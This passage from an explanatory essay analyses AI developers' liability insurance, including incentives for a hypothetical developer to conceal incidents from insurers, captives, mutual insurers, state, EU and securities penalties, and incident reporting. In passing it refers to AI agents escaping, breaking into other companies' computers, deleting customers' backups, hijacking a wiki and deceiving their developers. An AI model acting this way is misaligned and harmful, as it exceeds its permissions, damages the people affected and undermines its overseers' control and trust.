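| Insurer pays, then recovers from Larkfield | $400 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Non-rescindable policy | $400 million | Nothing | $400 million |

If the insurer paid the victims first and then sought repayment from Larkfield, everyone Larkfield harmed would be compensated and Larkfield would still face the whole penalty. If Larkfield had $600 million instead, it would have to repay the full $400 million, the same amount it would lose if the policy were voided. A judgment-proof developer would still have too little to lose, but the insurer would bear the shortfall instead of the victims.

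That would give the insurer a much better reason to check Larkfield's answers before selling the policy. In the earlier example, an insurer that could void the policy expected to keep $3.6 million of a dishonest Larkfield's $6 million premium when q was 70%, compared with $2 million from an honest one. If it had to pay the victims and could recover no more than $100 million, it would expect to lose $600,000 on the dishonest Larkfield, so it could no longer profit by ignoring a lie until there was a claim.

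Because of this extra risk, the insurer might charge poorer developers more, ask their investors to guarantee repayment, or refuse to cover them. Motor insurers can spread the cost of dishonest drivers over millions of policies, but an AI insurer might have only a handful of customers, and one large loss could bankrupt it. It would also need the same evidence to recover its money as to void the policy, and could have the same commercial reasons not to try. Still, judges might be more willing to enforce the penalty if they knew that injured people would still be paid.

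Larkfield and its insurer could write this arrangement into a policy voluntarily, but neither has much reason to. The insurer would take on more risk, and Larkfield would pay a higher premium to protect strangers if it lied to the insurer. Motor insurers accept the arrangement because the law requires it. The compulsory catastrophe cover that Trout proposes could have limits of $2 billion or more, but without a similar rule, a false answer on an application could leave victims with none of that money.

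## How much would an AI developer lose if its cover were voided?

A developer that misleads its insurer can lose no more than the insurer would have paid, and frontier developers seem to have far less cover than the $2 billion or more that Trout proposes. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Carrier Management (2025), another person put the figure significantly lower, but all the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the company's potential losses in court. No later figure for OpenAI seems to be public.

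### Small policies and very large companies

Even $300 million is small for OpenAI. The company had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), and a sale of employees' shares that month valued it at $500 billion.

Anthropic had to tell investors about its insurance in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October 2026. American companies publish this document before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents. Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic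 AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how much cover Anthropic has. The limits of its policies do not appear to be public.

Anthropic's copyright settlement gives some indication of how much a developer would lose. In July 2026 a judge gave final approval for Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for using pirated books to train Claude (AP, 2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover the settlement. The Financial Times had already reported that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds. It is unclear how much the insurers contributed, but if they had paid $300 million, Anthropic would still have had to pay the other 80%. California's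 Insurance Code also bars insurers from paying for losses that a policyholder caused wilfully. An insurer could have invoked that rule over the pirated books even if every answer on Anthropic's application was true.

Anthropic could afford the difference. It had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1 (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose in value, and that cash flow was positive. In November the company sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). The table assumes that Anthropic has as much cover as OpenAI reportedly had.

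| Measure of Anthropic's size | Amount | $300 million of cover as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Value when it sold shares in November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 0.02% |
| Money on hand, from the October filing | $131 billion | 0.2% |
| Revenue in the first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | 1.8%, or just over three days' revenue |

If such a company had a 2% chance each year of a loss that used up the whole $300 million, as in the Larkfield example, a lie would cost it only $6 million a year on average, even if its insurer were certain to discover the lie and void the policy. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every hour and a half in early 2026. The threat of losing the cover might still outweigh the saving on the premium, because a small policy has a small premium, but it would be too small to outweigh most other gains, such as the profit from releasing a model a month earlier.

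A developer with $131 billion could pay a $400 million claim, so it would bear the full cost of losing its cover. But not all of that money is spare. Ortutay reports that Anthropic has signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months.

Directors' and officers' cover matters more now that Anthropic has public shareholders, and Sellers reports that the company disclosed rising costs for it. When premiums rise, a company can save more by misleading its insurer, but the executives who sign the application may have little of their own at stake, because their last layer of personal cover often stays valid even if an answer was false. Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse other parties for certain losses without limit. Ordinary insurance policies have limits, so Anthropic would have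 to pay any part of an indemnity claim that exceeded its cover, whether or not it had been honest with its insurer.

### Losses that insurers never agreed to cover

If a policy excludes a loss, the developer has to pay for it whether or not the policy is voided. Great American, AIG and Berkley have asked regulators to approve exclusions for claims tied to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Insurers have a particular reason to exclude such claims for companies that build models, because one faulty model could lead thousands of customers to make claims in the same week. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the broker Aon, told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that became "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" (*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*).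 Insurers therefore have most reason to exclude the disasters that the public would most want a developer to be candid about.

Suppose Larkfield's $400 million policy excludes cyberattacks by its models, and such attacks account for three quarters of its 2% annual chance of a total loss. The risk of losing the policy would then cost it an average of q × $2 million a year instead of q × $8 million, where q is still the chance that the insurer discovers a lie after a loss and succeeds in acting on it. The premium should fall too, so Larkfield would also save less by lying.

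The exclusion has a bigger effect on what the insurer asks. An insurer that will never pay for a hacking claim has little reason to ask about escaped agents or hacking scores, so Larkfield would have no questions about them to answer. Under English law, Larkfield would not have to volunteer this information either, because a fact relevant only to an excluded loss would hardly influence a prudent insurer.

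### Lying to your own insurer

A developer can also avoid outside insurers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had considered "self insurance", which means putting aside investors' money to pay claims. It also reported that OpenAI had discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures (Briefly's summary of the article). The AI industry already uses captives for other risks. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes them spreading quickly as a way to insure data centres against physical damage.

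Voiding a policy is no threat to a developer insured by a captive, which is an insurer the developer owns. Suppose Larkfield puts $400 million into a captive, fails to mention an escaped agent on the application, and then suffers a $400 million loss. If the captive voids the policy, Larkfield must pay the damages itself, but its subsidiary keeps the $400 million it would have paid out. The captive's managers, whom Larkfield appoints, would also have no reason to look for what Larkfield left out.

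The threat returns if the captive buys reinsurance. Suppose it keeps the first $100 million of the risk and passes the other $300 million to outside reinsurers. They will ask about Larkfield's models, and if the captive passes on Larkfield's false answers, the reinsurers may be able to void their contract. Pine Top voided its contract with Pan Atlantic over the understated losses in 1982. So a developer with a captive can still lose the amount that the captive has reinsured.

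### Other penalties for false statements

A developer that conceals an incident from its insurer may also be concealing it from regulators and investors, and each can punish a false statement in its own way. The table compares the main penalties that apply to frontier developers.

| Penalty | What triggers it | Required state of mind | Maximum | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
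| Voided policy | A material falsehood or omission when buying insurance | Varies; often none | Loss of all cover under the policy | The insurer | In force |
| California's SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own safety framework; failure to report certain incidents | No intent needed, but a statement is exempt if it was both honest and reasonable | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since 1 January 2026 |
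| New York's RAISE Act | False statements or failure to file required reports | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Commission has had power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
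| US Securities Act, section 11 | A material falsehood or omission in the registration statement for a share sale | None for the company | The total price of the shares offered | Investors | Applies to Anthropic's November share sale |
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | A material falsehood or misleading half-truth connected with buying or selling shares | Intent, or in most courts recklessness | No fixed cap on investors' damages | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission; prosecutors if wilful | In force, for private companies too |

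The state laws have the smallest penalties. SB 53 fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is a minor expense for them unless the attorney general can prove many violations. The law is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A liability insurer would want to know if an agent broke into another company's computers or deleted a customer's backups. The break-in might fall outside both categories if it hurt nobody, and the deletion almost certainly would.

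SB 53 may do more for honesty by protecting employees who report serious dangers. If an engineer feels safe telling the attorney general that Larkfield hid an incident, Larkfield's insurer is also more likely to find out eventually.

The European penalty is much larger. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched the first, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $980 million, more than three times OpenAI's reported cover. The Commission can also impose a fine for a misleading answer to its questions without waiting for an accident, whereas an insurer usually punishes a lie only after a loss. For a company of that size, a 1% chance of the full fine would cost $9.8 million on average. A lie about a $300 million policy would cost $6 million on average, even if it were certain to be discovered. The Commission has yet to show how readily it will use this power.

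Securities law puts the most money at stake. Under section 11, people who bought shares sold under a false registration statement can recover their losses, up to the offering price, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83, so its theoretical maximum liability is about $81 billion, roughly 270 times OpenAI's reported cover. If a false statement about safety came to light and the shares fell 10% below the offering price as a result, investors could claim about $8 billion. These lawsuits matter more at Anthropic because its founders control 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, so other investors could not easily remove the people responsible.

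OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until next year, according to Ortutay, so section 11 does not yet apply to it. But investors who bought shares from it privately can already sue it for fraud if they can prove at least recklessness. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements covers half-truths but not pure omissions. An investor who was never told about a near miss would therefore need to find a statement that the omission made misleading, which an English insurer would not have to do.

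A huge penalty does not guarantee that a company will describe the danger frankly. Anthropic told investors in a filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks the company played down the danger "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Others might read the filing differently. A company can satisfy securities law with broad warnings, as long as it doesn't present a danger that has already materialised as merely possible. An underwriter can ask for more specific information, such as how many times an agent has escaped, and expect an answer.

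The duty to disclose to an insurer also covers facts that are too small for the other laws. If Larkfield's model caused a hospital $20 million of harm, investors in a trillion-dollar company would hardly notice, and the loss would be far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. But the loss could matter a great deal to the insurer that had to pay the hospital. The threat of losing cover can therefore give developers a further reason to disclose ordinary accidents and near misses, even though a developer that misleads the public about a catastrophe faces larger penalties.

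### Making developers buy more cover

The insurance mandate that Trout proposed in 2025 would apply only to catastrophe cover, leaving everyday risks to the voluntary market. It would bar developers from using pure captives, which insure only their owners. Without that bar, a wealthy developer could comply by moving its own money into a subsidiary.

The bar would need careful drafting, because Larkfield could buy a policy from an independent insurer that passed the whole risk back to Larkfield's captive, an arrangement called fronting. As long as the captive could pay, the independent insurer would lose nothing if Larkfield lied, so it would have little reason to check Larkfield's answers. A government that wanted honest answers would have to require outside companies to keep a substantial share of the risk.

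Higher limits increase what a developer would lose if its cover were voided, but this is partly offset because bigger policies cost more, so a lie saves more. Suppose again that a lie would cut Larkfield's premium by 40% and avoid a delay that would cost it $20 million in profit. The table uses the same 2% chance of a total loss and the same pricing method as before, and assumes that Larkfield could pay the whole loss itself.

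| Policy limit | Premium saved by lying | Total gain from lying | Average cost if the insurer always succeeds | Value of q at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $4 million | $24 million | $8 million | Never |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million | $40 million | 100% |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $60 million | $80 million | 75% |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $120 million | $200 million | 60% |

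(The earlier figure of $1.2 billion for the limit Larkfield would need is based on a fixed premium saving of $4 million.) These results probably overstate the mandate's effect, because they use a 2% annual chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, which is presumably much too high. If the chance were 0.2%, losing the cover would cost Larkfield at most $20 million on average, while the lie would gain it $30 million. A developer that couldn't pay $10 billion would lose even less if its cover were voided.

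A mandate might therefore do more to encourage honesty by changing what insurers do before they sell a policy. An insurer with billions of its own money at risk can afford to spend $5 million examining a developer's logs, and a developer that must have cover cannot avoid the examination by going uninsured. If private insurers refused to offer such large limits and the government agreed to pay for most of the losses from any catastrophe, insurers would have less reason to look for false answers.

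Some people want more AI insurance for a different purpose. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government measures to build a strong American market, so that insurance will speed up the use of AI. Such a market would probably cover businesses that use AI before it covered the companies that train frontier models, but it could still help insurers learn which questions to ask.

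### An insurer owned by rivals

Developers could also insure one another. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, have peers review incidents, and pool safety research. They argue that lawsuits do this badly because courts are slow and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout works for AIUC and the other two co-founded it, so all three could benefit if governments pushed developers towards specialised insurance.

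Sharing losses would give the members a reason to watch one another, but owning part of the insurer would not by itself make Larkfield more honest. Suppose Larkfield owns a fifth of the mutual and tells the lie that saves $4 million on a $400 million policy. Larkfield bears a fifth of the mutual's $4 million shortfall, so it gains only $3.2 million. If the mutual later voids the policy, Larkfield loses $400 million but owns a fifth of what the mutual saved, so its net loss is $320 million. The gain and the penalty both shrink by a fifth, so honesty still pays only when q is above 50%. If the mutual expelled liars and kept their share, the threshold would fall to about 40%. The mutual could improve honesty more by raising q, because engineers from other developers would know where to look for a hidden incident.

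Those engineers also work for Larkfield's competitors, which is the main reason to doubt that members would be candid. An honest report of a near miss might reveal that Larkfield has an unreleased model, what the model can do, and which safeguard failed. A rival could use this to plan its own releases or win over Larkfield's customers. Lawyers would also worry about competition law, since companies that exchange details of future products can be accused of collusion.

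The nuclear industry shows that peer review can work, but under easier conditions. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade plants in confidence. The operators' mutual insurer takes the results into account when it sets premiums. But most of those operators were utilities with local monopolies at the time, so a manager who admitted a fault to a visiting engineer did not risk losing customers to that engineer's employer.

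Shipowners are a closer match, because they compete for the same cargoes and still insure their liabilities through mutual clubs. They report accidents mainly to the club's professional managers, who handle the claims and can warn other members without naming the ship. An AI mutual could employ its own engineers and stop members' staff from seeing one another's files. Anonymity would be much harder to keep, though. A club may insure thousands of ships, while an AI mutual might have five members, and each could probably guess which of the other four had written a report.

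Developers' conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face led Anthropic to find three incidents of its own, which is the purpose a mutual would serve. But OpenAI admitted this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and it took even longer to disclose the hijacked German wiki.

Members would probably share incidents that outsiders were likely to discover, and serious faults that rivals might also have. They would be more reluctant to report a near miss if doing so would reveal a secret model. The mutual could rely less on their candour if its own engineers had the right to read each member's logs, with strict limits on what they could tell other members.

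## Do an insurer's findings reach anyone else?

Limits that stop a mutual's members from reading one another's files would also keep those files from everyone else. Ordinary insurance has the same effect, because a developer owes its duty of disclosure only to its insurer. Larkfield could tell its insurer everything about its escaped agent, its near miss and its unreleased model without regulators, customers or the public learning any of it. Insurance law does not require the insurer to share this information, and the insurer may have signed an agreement not to.

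The insurer can still act on what it learns. If it makes Larkfield run another month of tests, outsiders will be safer without knowing why. But they can't easily use Larkfield's insurance to judge its risk, because developers rarely publish their premiums or limits. A customer who asks for proof of cover usually gets a certificate showing the dates and the limit, but not what the developer told the underwriter.

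Applications become public when insurers sue over them. Anyone can read what Cottage Health told Columbia Casualty about its security, because the insurer copied the answers into its complaint. The public is therefore more likely to see an application the insurer considers false than one it believes.

### Reports that nobody writes

Cyber insurance offers a guide to what happens to an investigator's findings after an incident. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. The researchers interviewed lawyers at 70% of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators at 65% of the cybersecurity firms with similar ties. They took notes because recording made people uncomfortable, and later asked participants to check a summary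 of the findings. Such interviews can show how a practice works, but not exactly how common it is.

Lawyers often run the investigation after a cyberattack. Many insurers give customers an emergency number that connects them to a law firm, which then hires the investigators. This makes it easier to keep the findings out of a later lawsuit. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, including those with an expert who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers documents people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A report the company would have commissioned anyway, to fix its computers, may get neither protection.

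Lawyers became less confident about these protections in 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on a data breach. Many responded by avoiding written reports. None of the 23 breach lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer obtained written reports in 75% of cases before the ruling and in at most 25% afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

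Lawyers also edit the reports that investigators do write. One lawyer asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Some lawyers keep recommendations out of writing because a company that received nine and adopted three could look negligent if one of the other six would have stopped the next attack. Lawyers are more willing to ask for a report when the company's security was good, so the worst failures may be the least documented.

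Several lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators disagreed, and one pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses a company needed to block.

### What insurers fail to learn

Insurers pay for many of these investigations but almost never receive the findings in writing. Lawyers usually brief them by phone. A broker described lawyers who showed insurers slides but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter redesigned their company's approach to the risk using personal understanding and "not from real data".

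Lawyers worried that showing a privileged document to an insurer could end the privilege. Many thought an exception for parties with a common interest would probably prevent this, but no court had directly decided the question for cyber insurance. Some also feared that the insurer would use the findings to raise premiums or refuse the claim. Without a written report, the insurer is less likely to discover and prove a lie about the company's safeguards, which lowers q. Oddly, the lawyers most likely to insist on having no report were those who got much of their work from insurers.

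Insurers accept this partly because they also pay for any lawsuit that follows, so evidence against their customer can cost them money. They also feared losing business, and some would not have known how to read a technical report. Allen observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the infrastructure to verify customers' claims about their security.

Schwarcz and Wolff, who co-wrote the study, expect something similar in AI. They suggest that if AI companies faced greater liability, their insurers might pay for lawyers and symbolic safeguards without making the systems much safer. Trout, who is far more optimistic about insurance, agrees that a liability insurer may sometimes do better by investing in lawyers than in safety.

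No comparable interview study of AI insurance seems to exist. OpenAI and Anthropic published far more about their 2026 incidents than victims of cyberattacks usually do, but about a month after OpenAI's full report on the Hugging Face breach, a nonprofit sued OpenAI. If the report helps the plaintiffs win, lawyers at other developers will have a strong argument for writing less after an incident.

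### Could an honest application be used in court?

An insurance application creates a similar problem before anything has gone wrong, because it records what the developer knew. Suppose Larkfield tells its insurer in a September application that one of its agents almost deleted a customer's backups. The following spring, another of its agents deletes a hospital's records, and the hospital sues. To prove negligence, the hospital has to show that Larkfield should have foreseen the danger, and the application would be very good evidence that it did.

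The table gives the usual position in the United States, though states and individual judges differ.

| Document | Can the hospital get it? |
|---|---|
| Larkfield's liability policy | Yes, automatically in most federal lawsuits |
| Its insurance application | Not automatically; in California, only if it is part of the policy |
| Safety tests from before the accident | Usually, if they are relevant |
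| A lawyer-led investigation after the accident | Often not, if its main purpose was legal |
| The same investigation, once the insurer has a copy | Uncertain |
| Messages between the insurer and its reinsurers | Usually not |

The federal rule, in Justia's *Rule 26*, requires a defendant to hand over any insurance agreement that might pay the judgment. It does not mention applications, but a plaintiff can ask for one, and a federal judge can order the defendant to produce it if it is relevant. LexBlog reports that a plaintiff in California cannot obtain an application unless the policy incorporates it. National Law Review reports that most courts consider an insurer's communications with its reinsurers irrelevant, so the insurer can probably discuss Larkfield's near miss with them without having to give those communications to a plaintiff.

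Privilege would do little to protect the application, because Larkfield wrote it to buy insurance, not to get legal advice. Most safety tests aren't run to get legal advice either, so privilege would do little to protect them. Schwarcz and colleagues recount that the health insurer Premera suffered a data breach in 2015 and tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. The court didn't allow it, because the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though lawyers had supervised them. An insurer's files on Larkfield could also come out if the two went to court over a claim. Anderson Kill, a law firm that advises policyholders, explains that documents written in the ordinary course of business are not privileged.

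The Californian rule creates a trade-off for insurers. Making the application part of the policy helps an insurer rely on a false answer, as the insurer that failed to incorporate Xerox's accounts found out. But it also makes the true answers easier for injured people to read.

If Larkfield discloses honestly, its application could lead a jury to award more than its insurance covers. Suppose an accident would normally cost $400 million, the full limit of its policy, but a jury that saw the application would award $600 million. Larkfield would have to pay the extra $200 million. With a 2% chance of such an accident each year and a 50% chance that the plaintiffs obtain the application, honesty would cost Larkfield another $2 million a year on average. In the earlier example, a lie saved it $4 million in premium. The lie would now save it $6 million in total, so honesty would be cheaper only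 if q was above 75%, rather than 50%.

This example probably exaggerates the problem, because it assumes the hospital had no other way to learn about the near miss. The hospital's lawyers could ask for Larkfield's logs and question its engineers under oath. If they also found a false application, Larkfield would look much worse than if it had told the truth. Most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought fear of lawsuits did little to discourage security work before a breach, although some lawyers toned down alarming assessments.

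A nervous developer may be more likely to avoid writing things down than to lie. Larkfield could describe the near miss to the underwriter in a meeting and leave no written record. That could satisfy its duty, but if they later disagreed about what Larkfield had said, it might struggle to prove it had been honest.

### Learning from finished claims

Insurers can share what they learn without naming their customers. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers did this through the Closed Claims Project, in response to rising premiums. Trout and colleagues describe how the project gathered confidential claims data, looked for patterns and used them to develop safer practices. Anaesthetists who adopted these practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving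 death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. The project was not the only cause, since devices that monitor a patient's oxygen also spread during the 1980s.

Studying only closed claims largely avoids creating evidence for plaintiffs, because the dispute in each file is already over. But lawsuits can take years, and Trout and colleagues warn that many lessons from AI claims will be out of date within a year. A file on an agent from 2026 might be of little use to someone insuring the agents of 2029. The files would also leave out near misses, because they don't lead to claims.

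Insurers also have to be willing to share. American competition law lets them pool claims data, but many would rather keep theirs private to gain an advantage in pricing. Major cyber insurers did not form their data-sharing partnership, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Trout and colleagues think that AI insurers would give up less by sharing, since private data about such a fast-moving technology soon loses its value. They want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database covering near misses as well as losses. It would record what kind of system was involved, whether the company had released it, what went wrong and why.

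To improve the information in such a database, they recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Investigators would reconstruct what the agent did and examine management's decisions, including whether anyone ignored a warning from a test. Insurers have some power to demand this. Schwarcz and colleagues heard about a foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the investigator's report, and the policyholder gave in. Another insurer had drafted a policy term requiring customers to hand over all such reports.

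A company that lied on its application, though, could lose its cover by handing over the report. One cyber insurer tried to avoid this problem by talking to customers after it had paid them. Even then, customers often withheld information, although the insurer could refuse to renew their policies.

### Reporting beyond the insurer

Trout and colleagues conclude that governments will probably have to make some disclosure compulsory. They doubt that any voluntary system would persuade developers to reveal near misses that could hurt their reputations. Trout's employer, AIUC, would benefit from the extra data. But Schwarcz and Wolff, who expect much less from insurers, also think that information about AI incidents will probably improve only if regulators require reporting. They point out that Congress did not pass a broad reporting law for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure until 2022,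 after years of hoping that insurers would collect the data.

Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents, modelled on the US rules that require listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks. The EU already requires some incident reports, but Trout and colleagues note that much of this information will be available only to the authorities.

They also want a voluntary, anonymous database, perhaps at the US standards agency NIST. It would resemble NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and others can report a mistake to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lesson. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it promptly. An AI version would accept reports from individual employees as well as companies, so one of the five engineers who dealt with Larkfield's near miss could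 report it even if managers preferred to keep quiet. But there are so few frontier developers that a report detailed enough to teach the others much might identify the company.

Trout also proposes making developers liable for certain catastrophes even if they had not been careless. Plaintiffs would then have less need for documents proving carelessness, so developers would gain less by hiding evidence. American states made a similar change for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with helping to halve injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But a developer that had misled its insurer would still have a reason to hide the evidence.

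Schwarcz and colleagues propose instead that the law protect what a company writes while responding to a cyberattack, whether or not a lawyer was involved. In return, the company would have to publish a standard set of facts that regulators and plaintiffs could use. Under a similar rule for AI, Larkfield's engineers could write frankly about why an agent escaped, and the people it harmed could still find out which safeguards had failed.

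The proposal would not protect records from before an incident, because protecting them would make it harder to hold companies responsible for poor precautions. Larkfield's insurance application is such a record, so a candid answer in it could still help the hospital's case. A narrower rule could keep the application out of the hospital's lawsuit but give the hospital access to the logs and test results behind it. California already comes close to this when the application is not part of the policy.
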